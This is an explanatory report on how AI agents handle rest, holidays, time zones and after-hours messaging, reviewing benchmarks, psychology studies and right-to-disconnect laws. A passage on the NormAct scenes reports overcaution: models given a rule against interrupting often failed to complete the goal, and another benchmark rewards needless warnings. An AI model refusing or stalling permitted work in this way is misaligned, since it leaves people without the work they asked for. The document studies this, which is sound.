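### Why the scores are not everyday failure rates

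The researchers deliberately made the scenarios difficult, so GPT-5.2-pro's pass rate of 48.3% doesn't mean that it would mishandle half of a user's ordinary requests. A language model drafted each scenario and another model attempted it. If the attempt succeeded, the first model added a complication and the process repeated until an attempt failed or the process reached a set limit. After human review, the researchers kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed. This excluded tasks that all the models could do, which probably include most of what people ask their phones to do.

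Suppose, for illustration, that one request in fifty contains an unstated requirement, as the nap alarm did, and that an agent fails half of those requests. It would then mishandle one request in a hundred, which might still be too many for an agent that sends hundreds of messages a day.

Because of this selection, the scores are more useful for comparing models and studying how they fail than for predicting how often they will fail. Since at least one model must pass each scenario, every scenario has a solution, though not necessarily one that most users would want. The authors wrote or revised the scenarios, and two experts reviewed them. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter accept that these people's expectations may not match those of users from other cultures or age groups.

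The agents also could not ask the user anything. This is fairly realistic for an agent that works in the background, but it rules out what is often the best action, such as asking the manager about Ruth.

*π-Bench* (2026), by contrast, gives an agent credit for an unstated need if it either meets the need unprompted or asks a focused question about it. The test simulates five users, among them a pharmacist and a law trainee, across 100 tasks. GPT-5.4, which did poorly on the simulated phone, scored highest here, handling 67.0% of the needs before the user had to spell them out. The tasks in the two tests are too different to show how much being able to ask helped. The scoring also does not penalize needless questions, so an agent that pestered its user could do well.

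### AURA and looking before answering

If agents fail because they don't look, a designer could add a step that makes them consider what to look up. *AURA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, June 2026) tries this in a simulated town with five residents. Anyone can see where the residents are and what they are doing, but an agent has to look up whether they are free, what mood they are in and what they want.

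Suppose a user asks, "Where is Lin Wei?" The literal answer is that she is in the café, but the user may really want to know whether she is free to talk. AURA handles the question in three steps:

1. A language model guesses the unstated need and scores the gap between it and the literal question, from 0 (the literal answer is enough) to 1.
2. The score sets a limit on lookups. Below 0.2 the agent makes none, and a higher score allows more, up to three in this test.
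3. The agent makes its lookups and then answers.

Lin Wei's gap score is 0.6, which allows three lookups. The agent stops after two because it has learned that she is busy.

On 100 questions, the system scored 0.804 out of 1 for covering the unstated need. An ordinary agent with the same lookups scored 0.733, and one that answered from visible facts alone scored 0.223. Most of the benefit therefore came from the lookups, and the extra step added a little more. That step helped most with questions about availability (+0.29) and less with questions about whether something was appropriate (+0.11). It made answers about a person's hidden goals slightly worse.

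The limit was the simplest part of AURA and the most useful. AURA also suggests which lookups to make, but a version that kept the limit and dropped the suggestions scored 0.827 with fewer lookups. The gap score was good for deciding whether to look something up, but not for estimating how much doing so would help. The benefit over the ordinary agent was smaller on questions with higher gap scores.

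The evidence is limited. The main experiments used GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, both to answer the questions and to judge the answers. The researchers also wrote the questions and set the rules that determined each resident's hidden state. When eight people compared AURA's answers with the ordinary agent's, they rated AURA's as less factually accurate. Li and colleagues accept this rating and explain that AURA's answers contain more information, not all of which is supported by its lookups.

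Looking things up can also intrude on people, which the coverage score doesn't measure. In the simulated town, an agent can look up Lin Wei's mood. In an office, the equivalent might be reading Ruth's private messages to find out why she has gone quiet, which most people would mind more than a badly timed email. However, on 30 privacy-sensitive questions that needed only a factual answer, AURA never used a forbidden lookup, while an agent that planned its lookups in advance did so 79% of the time.

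### A fair test using the contract example

None of these tests shows whether an agent would handle Elin, Daniel and Ruth well, but together they suggest how to find out. The experimenter writes two versions of each scenario, changing one fact that should alter what the agent does. The manager's request stays the same every time and never mentions norms.

| Recipient | Version with the cue | Version without it | What should change |
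|---|---|---|---|
| Elin, Thursday at 20:00 | The staff directory gives her hours as 8:00 to 17:00 | It gives them as 13:00 to 22:00 | Hold the message until morning, or send it now |
| Daniel, Friday after sunset but before the office closes | His calendar shows him offline every week from Friday's sunset until Saturday night | It shows him offline at that time last week only | Hold the message until after the Sabbath, or send it now |
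| Ruth, Thursday at 19:00 | A note in the team chat says that her father has died | The note says that her father has retired | Ask the manager about another signatory, or send the request |

An agent should pass a pair only if it gets both versions right. An agent that holds every message would look considerate in the first version of each pair, and one that sends every message would look efficient in the second. Each would get half the scenarios right if they were scored separately, but would score zero if they were scored in pairs.

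Agents can also be needlessly cautious. In the *NormAct* scenes about asking for directions, stating the rule against interrupting raised the share of trials in which models followed it from 68.7% to 92.7%. But the share in which they also reached the goal fell from 56.0% to 42.7%. In half of the trials with the rule, the models interrupted nobody but failed to ask for directions successfully. *Keep It InMind* (2026), which presents a memory benchmark, cautions that an agent could improve its score by warning too often, since "over-eagerness costs nothing" in the test.

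The agent should also be able to ask the manager questions, with a small penalty for each. A message asking Ruth whether this is a bad time should count as contacting her.

Recording what the agent opened would also help distinguish an agent that never looked at the team chat from one that read the note about Ruth's father and sent the reminder anyway. The second agent gave the note too little weight, which a better search tool wouldn't fix. The experimenter can then describe the same situation to the same model in a new conversation and ask what a considerate colleague would do. A correct answer after a wrong action is direct evidence of the gap between knowing and acting. The experimenter could also vary how the archive reveals a norm, since the agents in *NormGym* learned from their own violations but not from watching other agents.

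The people who judge which action is right should resemble the recipients. Daniel's scenarios need judges who keep the Sabbath and work with people who don't, and Ruth's need judges who have been bereaved while employed. Managers are the wrong judges because they don't receive the reminders. Other language models are also risky judges because they may miss the same things as the tested model. The recipients should be fictional, since it would be wrong to send a newly bereaved person a reminder just to test how it feels.

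Even suitable judges will disagree, and a majority vote can give the wrong answer. Suppose ten people with jobs like Elin's consider an evening message. Six would rather have it now, and waiting until morning would be a small nuisance to them, a harm of 1. The other four would be very upset to get it, a harm of 10. A vote favours sending, but sending does an average harm of 4 and waiting only 0.6, so waiting is the better choice for an agent that knows nothing else about Elin.

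If judges say how much they would mind each action, as well as which they would prefer, the experimenter can score an action by its average harm. An agent can then also score better by finding out more. If Elin's profile mentions that she likes to clear her inbox in the evening, an agent that reads it can send the message at once and cause no harm.

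## Tests on dates, time zones and holidays

An agent needs three abilities to avoid disturbing Daniel on the Sabbath. It has to compute when the sun sets in London that Friday, know that Daniel's Sabbath starts then even though most of his colleagues don't observe it, and change its plan by writing earlier or waiting until Saturday night. An agent that lacks any one of these abilities sends the same badly timed reminder, so a developer who sees only the reminder can't tell what to fix.

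Researchers have tested date arithmetic thoroughly and planning in several ways, but they have hardly tested whether an agent knows what a date means to the person it is writing to. The evidence on holidays is mostly about when they fall.

### Clock arithmetic

*When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) tested seven language models on problems involving clock changes, time zones, the date line, week numbers and business days. An answer one minute off counted as wrong. When the clocks go forward, one minute after 1:59 can be 3:00, and when they go back, the same time can occur twice. Time zones can also differ by part of an hour. Kathmandu, for example, is five hours and 45 minutes ahead of London in winter.

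The researchers used a program to generate 10,000 questions from templates but gave the two commercial models only 1,000 of them. GPT-5 Pro wrote another 500 that resemble requests people make at work, and three people checked them.

| Model | Template questions correct | Work-style questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 76.9% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 57.3% | 57.8% |
| Phi-4 | 40.8% | 28.0% |
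| Mistral 7B | 19.0% | 17.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 18.4% | 10.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.8% | 12.0% |

The seventh model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored zero because it mostly repeated the question. All seven are small or cheap models, and the leading models of late 2026 very probably do better.

Further training on 60,011 template questions raised four of the models' scores on new template questions to between 75% and 87%. But the three with usable results on both sets answered only 37% to 45% of the work-style questions correctly. Part of this gap comes from the test. For example, the two answer keys write week numbers differently, and Mistral gave no answer to 68 of the 500 work-style questions. But these problems are too small to explain a gap of 36 to 47 percentage points. The two commercial models did about equally well on both sets, so the work-style questions aren't much harder in themselves. The trained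 models probably learned the templates more than the rules of the calendar.

The study did not test any model with a calendar tool. The researchers computed the template answers with a standard time-zone library, so an agent that understood the question and called the same library should get nearly all of those answers right. The researchers recommend using such libraries in practice.

The benchmark leaves out movable holidays and every calendar except the Gregorian one. Its business-day questions skip weekends but not public holidays. Under its rule, five business days counted from Saturday 19 December 2026 end at 09:00 on Christmas Day. A model could therefore get a perfect score and still book meetings on public holidays.

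A time-zone library can calculate meeting times, but it can't decide who should get the inconvenient hour or adjust when the clocks change. *Deep Personalization* (2026), which concerns assistants that observe a user's work and offer help, gives the example of a team in Singapore, London and Los Angeles. American clocks go forward halfway through the team's two-week project. If its daily meeting is at 08:00 in Los Angeles, it starts at 16:00 in London and midnight in Singapore in the first week, then at 15:00 and 23:00 in the second. In the example, the assistant must keep the Los Angeles time fixed, so the members in London and Singapore have to adjust.

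### Conversion between calendars

Many festivals follow calendars other than the Gregorian calendar. The Islamic calendar follows only the moon, so Eid al-Fitr falls earlier each Gregorian year. The Hebrew and Chinese calendars also follow the moon, but add a month in some years to stay in step with the seasons.

*SPAN* (Miao, Fu and Wei, 2025) tested six models on converting dates between the Gregorian calendar and the Chinese, Hebrew, Islamic, Persian and Indian Shaka calendars. A typical question gives today's date in one calendar and asks for the date some days or weeks later in another. Other questions ask when a festival will fall in a future year. The researchers set "today" to 1 July of every fifth year from 1960 to 2060, which produced 37,380 questions.

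The models averaged only 34.5%. Four of the six scored 3 to 13 percentage points higher on festivals than on ordinary dates, probably because festival dates are common in training text. All six did worse on future dates than on past ones, and when converting into the Gregorian calendar than from it. Both weaknesses matter for scheduling because an agent usually needs the Gregorian date of a festival that hasn't happened yet.

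The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models would do. The scores were probably too high even for those models, because some questions were yes-or-no and the correct answer to those was always yes.

A calendar tool helped much more than a stronger model did. Miao and colleagues had GPT-4o write and run a short program that called a calendar-conversion function, then read the result. This agent averaged 95.3%. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, scored 59.3% without the tool, and GPT-4o with web search scored 43.7%.

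But Miao and colleagues used the same conversion function to produce the answer key. So the 95.3% shows that the agent could call the function properly, not that the function's dates match the ones governments and religious authorities announce. Their list of 21 festivals also includes no Jewish ones.

*Can Language Models Handle a Non-Gregorian Calendar?* (2025) found a similar pattern for the Japanese calendar, which counts years by imperial era. The leading models handled basic conversions, but most models struggled with harder tasks.

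Some dates can't be settled by calculation. *Fanar-Sadiq* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about Islam and calculates dates with fixed rules, using the Saudi Umm al-Qura calendar. The system attaches a warning to every date, because local sightings of the moon can change the day and regional authorities may differ by one day.

### What a date means to a person

*Fanar-Sadiq*'s calendar tool also labels each of more than 20 events as a religious obligation, a recommended practice or a commemoration. An agent could use the labels to estimate how much people would mind a work message that day. But the labels don't show how a particular person observes the event. One Muslim colleague may take the whole week off for Eid al-Fitr, while another works through it.

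Most scheduling systems treat the calendar as a complete record of when someone is free. In *ScheduleMe*, Wijerathne, Nimasha and colleagues (2025) built an assistant that checks availability by looking for events in a Google calendar. They tested it with 120 commands in six languages and counted a command as successful if the assistant took the requested action with the right details, so booking a meeting on Eid would have counted as a success if the user had asked for it. The assistant succeeded with all 20 English commands and 13 of the 20 Chinese ones.

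The meeting agent in *Simplicity is Enough* (2026) checks the participants' Outlook calendars and books the meeting if nothing clashes, but never on a weekend. If "weekend" means Saturday and Sunday, the agent would wrongly avoid Sundays and allow Fridays in Saudi Arabia, where the weekend is Friday and Saturday.

Other tests protect rest and prayer, but only when they are in the calendar. In a scheduling task from *MASBench* (2026), simulated calendars include entries such as "Rest: breakfast", and a meeting time is correct if everyone is free for 20 minutes. The team in *Deep Personalization* has a block for Friday prayer that must stay clear. In the scheduling scenarios of *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, agents acting for professors and students succeed only if they agree on times and keep every existing commitment. Real calendars often lack such entries, as Daniel's does for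 the Sabbath.

A test can penalise an agent for acting on considerations that the calendar doesn't show. In *Agent-Diff*, Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) gave nine models 60 Google Calendar tasks. The models' average scores ranged from 41 to 88 out of 100. A task fails if the agent makes any change that the answer key doesn't call for. One task asks the agent to schedule an event on Saturday evening at a time when a colleague is free. An agent that booked Sunday instead because it thought Saturday evening was a poor choice would fail.

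### Choosing between meetings

*PEARL* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could learn a user's priorities from a year of calendar conflicts. The study invented ten users in two organisations and gave them hidden priorities that depended on their jobs, such as putting deadlines or staff first. In each round, the agent saw overlapping events and up to 20 earlier rounds, and had to accept one event and decline the rest.

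Over 104 decisions, GPT-5 was wrong 35% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 38%, compared with 80% for random choice among the five events in each conflict. Both models barely improved with experience. GPT-5's error rate was only about 9% lower in the last quarter of the year than in the first.

The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to keep and revise a short list of the user's apparent priorities. The training rewarded it for correct decisions, for ranking the right event highly and for using the list. Training lowered its error rate from 45% to 12%, and the trained model's error rate fell by 76% over the year. Giving the model the list without training lowered the error rate only to 41%. So training can teach a model to infer priorities from a calendar, at least when those priorities follow fixed rules.

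Li and colleagues say that the rules leave out fatigue, stress and interpersonal context, giving the example of a user who isn't in the mood for meetings. Their examples of reasons for declining include deadlines, travel and a senior colleague's demands, but not rest or holidays. The format also makes rest difficult to represent, because the agent must accept exactly one event each time and can never keep the slot free.

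### Whose convenience counts

In May 2026, Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench* tested agents that arrange a meeting for a user. The agent manages the user's calendar for one day and has a score from 0 to 1 for how much the user likes each slot. Another agent asks for a meeting at a time that clashes with something in the calendar. At least three slots are free for both sides, and the two agents have up to ten rounds to agree.

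The main score is the share of the available value that the agent secures for its user. Suppose the user rates the three shared slots 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. Booking the best slot scores 1, the worst scores 0, and the middle one scores (0.5 − 0.2)/(0.9 − 0.2), or about 0.43. A separate score measures whether the agent negotiated competently, for instance by checking the calendar and proposing the user's favourite slot first.

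The four models nearly always booked a meeting, but on average they secured less than half of the available value. Telling them to consult every source and push for the user helped GPT-5.4 most, raising its score by 0.21, and barely helped GPT-4.1. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with a good outcome and a competent process in 90% of calendar tasks.

The agent gets no credit for choosing a time that suits the other person. Microsoft Research made that person's preferences the inverse of the user's, so the agent's score rises as the slot gets worse for them. If the day were a Friday and the user's favourite slot fell after sunset, an agent that got Daniel to accept it would score 1. Rest and holidays affect the score only if they change how the user rates the slots. Microsoft Research acknowledges that the scores don't account for the relationship between the two people, and that the scenarios cover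 only English-language American business.

This matters more if developers also train on such scores. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) uses an adapted version of the calendar task to train small models to steer meetings towards their own principal's preferred time. That is reasonable protection against a pushy stranger, but colleagues who work together for years usually want some compromise.

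*CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) scored how agents shared the inconvenience of rescheduling. Five agents, each with a private calendar of 16 slots, arranged five meetings one after another, with three agents taking part in each. To make room, agents could move errands, which carried a penalty of 1, 2 or 3 points, or meetings they had already arranged. Some commitments could not be moved. The fairness score measured how far each agent's avoidable penalties were from the group's average.

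The seven models scheduled between 77% and 93% of their meetings. When costs varied, GPT-5.4 Mini incurred 1.49 points of avoidable cost per game, compared with 0.24 to 0.59 for the others, and its burden was also furthest from the average. In trial runs, models had treated costs of 1, 2 and 3 as nearly the same, so the researchers displayed them as 1, 10 and 100. A developer who wants an agent to protect people's rest may similarly need to exaggerate how much rest matters.

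Agents in this design can also say that a slot is unavailable or inconvenient without saying why, so Daniel's agent could protect his privacy by ruling out Saturday without mentioning his religion. But Zou and colleagues found that when agents shared too little, other agents could lack the information they needed to share the burden fairly.

### A call in the week of Eid al-Fitr

Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027 the manager in London asks an agent to arrange an hour-long call for the following week between Daniel in London, Noura in Riyadh and Aisyah in Kuala Lumpur. Both women celebrate Eid, and all three calendars are empty.

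Riyadh is three hours ahead of London that week, and Kuala Lumpur is eight hours ahead. If everyone works from nine to five, the three cities share no working hours, so someone has to meet outside theirs. The best compromise is probably 08:00 in London, which is 11:00 in Riyadh and 16:00 in Kuala Lumpur.

The Umm al-Qura calendar puts Eid al-Fitr on Tuesday 9 March 2027. Moon sightings could still change the day, and Malaysia could celebrate a day later than Saudi Arabia.

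| Day | Daniel, London | Noura, Riyadh | Aisyah, Kuala Lumpur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 8 March | Working | Working, probably the last day of Ramadan | Working and fasting |
| Tue 9 March | Working | Eid, by calculation | Eid, or one more day of fasting |
| Wed 10 March | Working | Eid holiday | Eid holiday |
| Thu 11 March | Working | Eid holiday | Holiday if Eid starts on Wednesday |
| Fri 12 March | Working until shortly before sunset, at about 18:00 | Weekend | Working |
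| Sat 13 March | Sabbath until nightfall | Weekend | Weekend |
| Sun 14 March | Weekend | Working, if the Eid break is over | Weekend |

An agent that saw only the empty calendars might well choose Wednesday, in the middle of the week, when two of the three people are celebrating with their families. Only Monday is a working day for everyone, but it is probably the eve of the holiday. Many people travel home then, so Noura or Aisyah may already have left.

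The agent would do better to ask the manager whether the call could happen at 08:00 on Thursday 4 March or wait until the week of 15 March. If it has to be in the week of Eid, the agent could offer Monday and make it easy to decline. It shouldn't assume Tuesday will be an ordinary day in Kuala Lumpur, because Aisyah may not know until Monday evening whether Tuesday is Eid.

### Errors a calendar tool can fix

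Good calendar data would prevent several mistakes in this example, but not all of them.

| Mistake | Would a tool prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Starting the call at noon in London, which is 20:00 in Kuala Lumpur | Yes, with a time-zone library |
| Expecting Eid on 20 March because that was the date in 2026 | Yes, with a calendar converter |
| Treating Sunday as a day off in Riyadh | Yes, with data on each country's working week |
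| Relying on a single calculated date for Eid | Partly: it can mark both possible days, but the agent has to check the announcement |
| Sending Daniel a reminder at 18:30 on Friday | Only if the agent also knows that he keeps the Sabbath |
| Treating Aisyah's empty Wednesday as free | Yes, with a list of Malaysian public holidays |
| Treating a Muslim colleague's empty Wednesday in London as free | No, because Eid is not a public holiday in Britain |
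| Choosing the eve of Eid because it is technically a working day | No |

These tools are reliable and cost little to run, so an agent that schedules anything across borders should use them instead of calculating dates without them. It should also look up the holidays where each recipient lives, because the manager's holiday list would not include Eid.

The remaining problem is mostly a lack of information about individuals. An employer could reduce it by inviting everyone, once a year, to block out the days they want to keep free, marked only as "unavailable". That would protect Daniel and the Muslim colleague in London without requiring either to disclose a religion. It would work less well for people who forget, or who worry that the blocks make them look less committed.

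### Recorded holiday errors

There are few public records of scheduling assistants getting holidays wrong. The closest documented case is an agent managing a café in Stockholm that forgot its staff's leave requests, which was a failure of memory rather than a mistake about the calendar.

The shortage of records of these errors is weak evidence that they are rare. When an agent books a meeting on someone's holiday, that person usually declines or suggests another day, and nobody reports it. Some people probably attend without complaining. In either case, the software may log a success because it created the event it was supposed to create. A company could roughly estimate how common these errors are by checking whether people decline or move an agent's invitations more often when the meeting falls on a holiday than when it falls on an ordinary day.

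## Messages outside working hours: studies of recipients and the law

An agent can use a time-zone library to find out that it is eight in the evening in Stockholm, but not how much a message would bother someone there at that hour. Psychologists have studied how people react to late messages from colleagues, and several countries have made rules about them. This evidence is directly about rest, but nearly all of it concerns human senders, so we can only infer what it means for agents.

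### The email urgency bias

*You Don’t Need to Answer Right Away!* (Giurge and Bohns, 2021) analysed a survey of 1,515 US employees, 51.1% of whom sent or answered work email outside normal hours. Giurge and Bohns then ran eight experiments with 4,004 people to test whether senders and receivers see such emails the same way. They randomly assigned most participants to be the sender or the receiver of a work email, usually a non-urgent one. Receivers rated from 1 to 7 how much the sender expected and wanted a quick reply, and how important one was to the sender. Senders rated the same things about themselves.

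Receivers gave higher ratings than senders in all eight experiments. Giurge and Bohns call this gap the email urgency bias. The table covers the six main experiments.

| What participants recalled or imagined | Participants | Receivers' rating | Senders' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real emails from recent evenings and weekends | 739 public employees in Spain | 3.64 | 2.63 |
| An email after work | 251 | 4.01 | 3.19 |
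| A weekend email, urgent for half of them | 603 | 4.87 | 4.27 |
| An email, in the evening for half of them and in working hours for the rest | 411 | 3.73 | 3.22 |
| An evening email | 449, about half in this condition | 3.76 | 2.76 |
| An evening email with no note about urgency | 852, about a quarter in this condition | 3.82 | 2.89 |

Receivers' ratings were on average 0.54 standard deviations higher than senders'. With a gap of that size, a randomly chosen receiver gives a higher rating than a randomly chosen sender about 65% of the time, so the two groups' ratings overlap a lot.

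Receivers do take the time of day into account, but perhaps not enough. In the fifth experiment, senders' ratings were 0.92 points lower in the evening than during the working day, while receivers' ratings were only 0.30 points lower. In the fourth experiment, though, the gap between senders' and receivers' ratings was not significantly different in the evening than during the day.

Senders and receivers never rated the same email, and in most of the experiments the email was imaginary. Senders may also have understated their impatience, since few people like to admit they want a colleague to work on a Saturday. In one of the two supplementary experiments, outside observers also judged the exchange. Their ratings fell between those of senders and receivers but closer to the senders', which suggests that most of the gap comes from receivers. The emails always came from a colleague, and Giurge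 and Bohns didn't vary who was senior, so the results can't show how Elin would read a late message from her manager.

### Saying that there is no rush

In the last experiment, some emails ended with a line saying that this was "not an urgent matter" and that the receiver could get to it whenever they could. The line lowered receivers' ratings of evening emails from 3.82 to 2.97, close to the senders' 2.82, even though all the participants already knew that the email wasn't urgent.

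The line had no significant direct effect on how stressful people thought the evening email would be to receive. Giurge and Bohns argue that it helped indirectly, by making receivers think senders expected a slower reply, but this rests on an exploratory analysis.

An agent could easily add such a line to every non-urgent message. Each participant saw it only once, though, and people might stop noticing it if they saw it often. The line also has to be true. If an agent writes "whenever you can" and sends a reminder two hours later, the recipient has no reason to believe the phrase next time.

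Agents have one advantage over people here because they can know their own follow-up schedule. An agent could tell Elin that it won't write again before ten on Friday morning, and keep to that. Nobody seems to have tested whether this reassures people more than a vague "no rush".

### Evidence of harm

It is harder to show that late email harms people. In the Spanish survey, employees who thought colleagues expected a quick reply also reported more stress and lower wellbeing. But Giurge and Bohns measured stress and wellbeing before they assigned anyone to a role, so the assignment can't have caused either. Stressed people may be more likely to assume that their colleagues expect a quick reply. The estimated indirect effect on wellbeing was also tiny, about −0.01 on a standardised scale.

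The experiments with imagined emails are better evidence of cause, but they measured only the stress people expect to feel. In the fifth experiment, participants rated an evening email as more stressful than a daytime one (2.73 against 2.32 out of 7), and receivers rated the email as more stressful than senders predicted (2.71 against 2.35). In the sixth experiment, which was nearly twice as large, neither difference was significant.

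More general research on email and stress is similarly split between correlational studies and experiments. Giurge and Bohns cite a 2016 study by Belkin and colleagues, which linked time spent on email after hours to burnout and, through burnout, to worse work-life balance. This is a correlation, and a demanding job could cause all three. In the experiment reported in *Checking Email Less Frequently Reduces Stress* (Kushlev and Dunn, 2015), participants limited themselves to checking email three times a day for one week and checked as often as they liked for another. They reported less stress in the restricted week, but the experiment did not vary when their colleagues wrote.

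The evidence therefore supports assigning some harm to a late message, but it does not give developers a specific figure to use when weighing interruption against delay.

### A right to ignore or a duty not to send

At least 15 countries have adopted laws or rules since 2017 that let employees ignore work messages after hours, according to the CalMatters opinion piece *Californians need to disconnect from work after hours* (2026). Such laws suggest that many people mind late messages. Because legislators rarely regulate behavior that isn't happening, the laws also suggest that disapproval alone wasn't stopping people from sending them.

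The main difference between these rules is who has to hold back.

| Place | What the rule provides | Is a late message itself a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| France | Firms with 50 or more employees must negotiate their own rules | Depends on the firm's rules |
| Portugal | Employers must not contact employees during rest periods, except in cases of force majeure | Yes |
| Australia | Employees may refuse to read or answer, unless the refusal is unreasonable | No |
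| Ireland | A code of practice recognises a right not to work routinely outside normal hours | Not an offence, but the code discourages it |

France's 2016 law only obliges larger firms to negotiate over the right to disconnect, according to Actu Alt Plus' *50 salariés, le droit à la déconnexion* (2026), though people often describe it as a ban on evening email. This is a problem for an agent, which may know the statute from its training but has probably never seen a particular firm's agreement.

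Since 2022, Portugal's Labour Code has given employers a duty not to contact employees during their rest periods. Employees don't have to refuse messages or judge whether a refusal would be reasonable, but the employer, or its agent, has to know when each person is resting before it writes.

Australia's workplace regulator, the Fair Work Ombudsman, explains in *Right to disconnect begins today* (2024) that employees may refuse to monitor, read or respond to messages outside working hours, unless the refusal is unreasonable. The right began on 26 August 2024 for businesses with 15 or more employees and a year later for smaller ones. Whether a refusal is unreasonable depends on factors such as the reason for the contact, the employee's role, any pay for being available, and caring responsibilities. A union leaflet, *Right to disconnect*, gives the example of Mya, whose team leader emails her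 after she has gone home. The team leader may send the email, but Mya may leave it until she is back at work.

The Fair Work Ombudsman's *Right to disconnect* page gives an example of an employee whose refusal to respond after hours could be unreasonable. Elizabeth leaves work at five. Soon afterwards, her manager learns that a client needs documents by ten the next morning, which will take about three hours to prepare. Elizabeth is on her way to the gym and doesn't answer the manager's calls. At eight she reads a text explaining the situation and decides it's too late to reply.

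Enforcement is fairly mild. The employer and employee must first try to settle a dispute at work, according to Mondaq's *The right to disconnect*. If that fails, the Fair Work Commission can order the employer not to discipline the employee, or order the employee to stop refusing contact. It can't award compensation, but breaching its orders can bring a penalty of up to A$18,780. The first ruling to test the law, in 2026, involved an employer who allegedly expected staff to respond to numerous TikTok videos sent out of hours (McNamara, 2026, *Right to Disconnect legislation is also right to ignore, SA tribunal clarifies*).

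Besides the employee's right to switch off, Ireland's 2021 code includes a duty to respect other people's, for instance by not routinely emailing or calling them outside normal hours. Breaking the code is not an offence in itself, but an employee can cite it in a legal dispute. *‘Don’t join Zoom from the beach’* (The Irish Times, June 2026) reported a reminder to workers that they have a right to switch off on summer leave.

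Sweden, where Elin works, seems to have no right-to-disconnect statute. It relies on collective agreements and general rules about working time and the work environment. Swedish law gives most employees eleven hours of rest a day, but that doesn't settle whether an unread email interrupts the rest. The reaction to a Stockholm café's AI manager that messaged staff at night suggests that the norm against such messages can be strong without a statute.

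Other governments are still adding rules. Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Civil Service Adopts Right to Disconnect, New Teleworking Rules* reported in October 2026 on a right to disconnect for Luxembourg's civil servants.

### Proposals in Michigan and California

Four senators introduced the Michigan Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 948* (2026) on 7 May, and the Senate referred it to its labor committee. The bill would stop employers from requiring employees to read or answer work messages outside their usual hours, and from retaliating against those who don't. Employees could also set extra hours when they are available.

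In July, SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, called the bill's prospects uncertain and asked whether sending a late email would break the law (*Michigan lawmakers propose right to disconnect bill*). The bill bars *requiring* a response, so just sending an email appears to be lawful. Small-business representatives object that the bill would burden firms with staff in several time zones (Briscoe, 2026, *Michigan’s “right to disconnect” bill*).

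One exception covers any notice that "needs to be timely delivered" to all or some of an employer's employees. This is so broad that an agent could use it to justify almost any reminder.

California's earlier bill died in committee in 2024, largely over its cost to state agencies, and it appears to have no successor yet. On 1 December 2026, CalMatters published its call to revive the bill. Accounts differ on what the bill would have done. In SHRM's *Right to disconnect bill defeated*, a lawyer describes a right to ignore messages, while SHRM's article on Michigan describes a general prohibition on sending them.

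### Whether the laws changed behaviour

There is little good evidence that these laws changed what people do. Two years after the Australian law began, the Centre for Future Work's *Go Home on Time Day 2026* (2026) reported that employees did an average of 3.2 hours of unpaid overtime in the survey week. Unpaid work continued, but this does not show that the law failed, because the figure has no comparison group and includes people who stayed late at the office.

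Simple comparisons over time are also misleading because after-hours work is increasing, so late contact could rise even if a law is working. CalMatters cites Microsoft research in which the number of meetings after 8 p.m. rose 16% in a year. AI may be adding to the trend. Unions NSW's *AI fails to reduce workloads as unpaid overtime becomes further entrenched* (2026) reports that one in eight Australian workers have done more unpaid overtime since their workplaces introduced AI. But that doesn't show that AI caused the increase, and the union federation has an interest in the answer.

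Australia introduced the right in stages, which allows a better test. For a year, it covered a business with 16 employees but not one with 13, so researchers could compare how after-hours replies changed in businesses just above and just below the threshold. They should count replies as well as messages, because a right to ignore messages can succeed even if workers receive just as many.

### An agent's message as contact from the employer

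Courts have not yet settled whether a message from an AI agent counts as contact from the employer. The question may matter little in Australia, where the right to disconnect also covers contact from third parties. Michigan's bill defines "employer" to include "an agent of an employer", but "agent" is the ordinary legal term for someone authorised to act for another, and the bill doesn't mention software. Even so, if a manager uses software to demand a reply that night, the law would most likely treat the demand as the manager's own.

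Under a duty not to send, an agent must know the recipient's hours before it writes. If the law instead gives recipients a right to ignore messages, the agent can write at any time, but it shouldn't chase the person that evening, copy in the boss or include slow replies in a performance report. In the contract example, Daniel's fourth reminder also went to his boss. If the boss held Daniel's silence against him, a law against retaliation could apply, even though each reminder was lawful when the agent sent it.

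Michigan's bill would allow a fine of up to $500 per violation. If the state treated each message as a separate violation, an agent that demanded an evening reply from 200 employees could expose their employer to up to $100,000 in fines.

The bill would make some of the agent's work easier, though, because it protects employees who use an email signature or automatic reply to say they are unavailable, and an agent can read both.

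### Whether people feel the same pressure from an AI sender

Giurge and Bohns did not test AI senders. They think the bias arises because receivers worry that replying slowly will make them seem less committed. A message from an agent at three in the morning should cause less of this worry, because nobody is waiting up for an answer. But an agent can also record everyone's response times exactly and report them to the manager, which could increase the worry.

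Researchers could test this by repeating the evening-email experiment with identical text and three descriptions of the sender: a colleague, the colleague's AI agent, and an agent that passes response times to a manager. If recipients felt the most pressure with the third, their main concern would be who sees that they haven't replied. Until someone runs this test, it seems safer to assume that people feel at least some pressure to answer an agent.

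### Delayed delivery and Volkswagen's server rule

Giurge and Bohns also suggest that senders write emails when it suits them and schedule delivery for working hours, though they didn't test this. Scheduling is probably better for Elin than a reassuring line, because she doesn't see the email that evening and so can't misjudge the sender's expectations.

In 2011, Volkswagen applied the same idea to all email sent to its employees in Germany on union-negotiated pay agreements. Under an agreement with its works council, which represents employees, the company's servers stopped forwarding email to these employees' BlackBerry phones 30 minutes after their shift ended and resumed 30 minutes before the next one.

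A rule like this suits AI agents well because it works on the recipient's side. It protects the recipient even if the sender is badly designed or doesn't take the norm into account. For example, a thousand agents could write to Elin at midnight and her phone would stay silent.

But the rule didn't apply to senior managers, and employees could still use their phones for calls. Like other fixed quiet hours, it also couldn't allow for an emergency or a bereavement.

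Holding a message can also leave the recipient too little time to act on it. If an agent held the client's request to Elizabeth until eight the next morning, she would have two hours to do three hours of work. Before delaying a message, an agent should check how long the task will take as well as when it is due.

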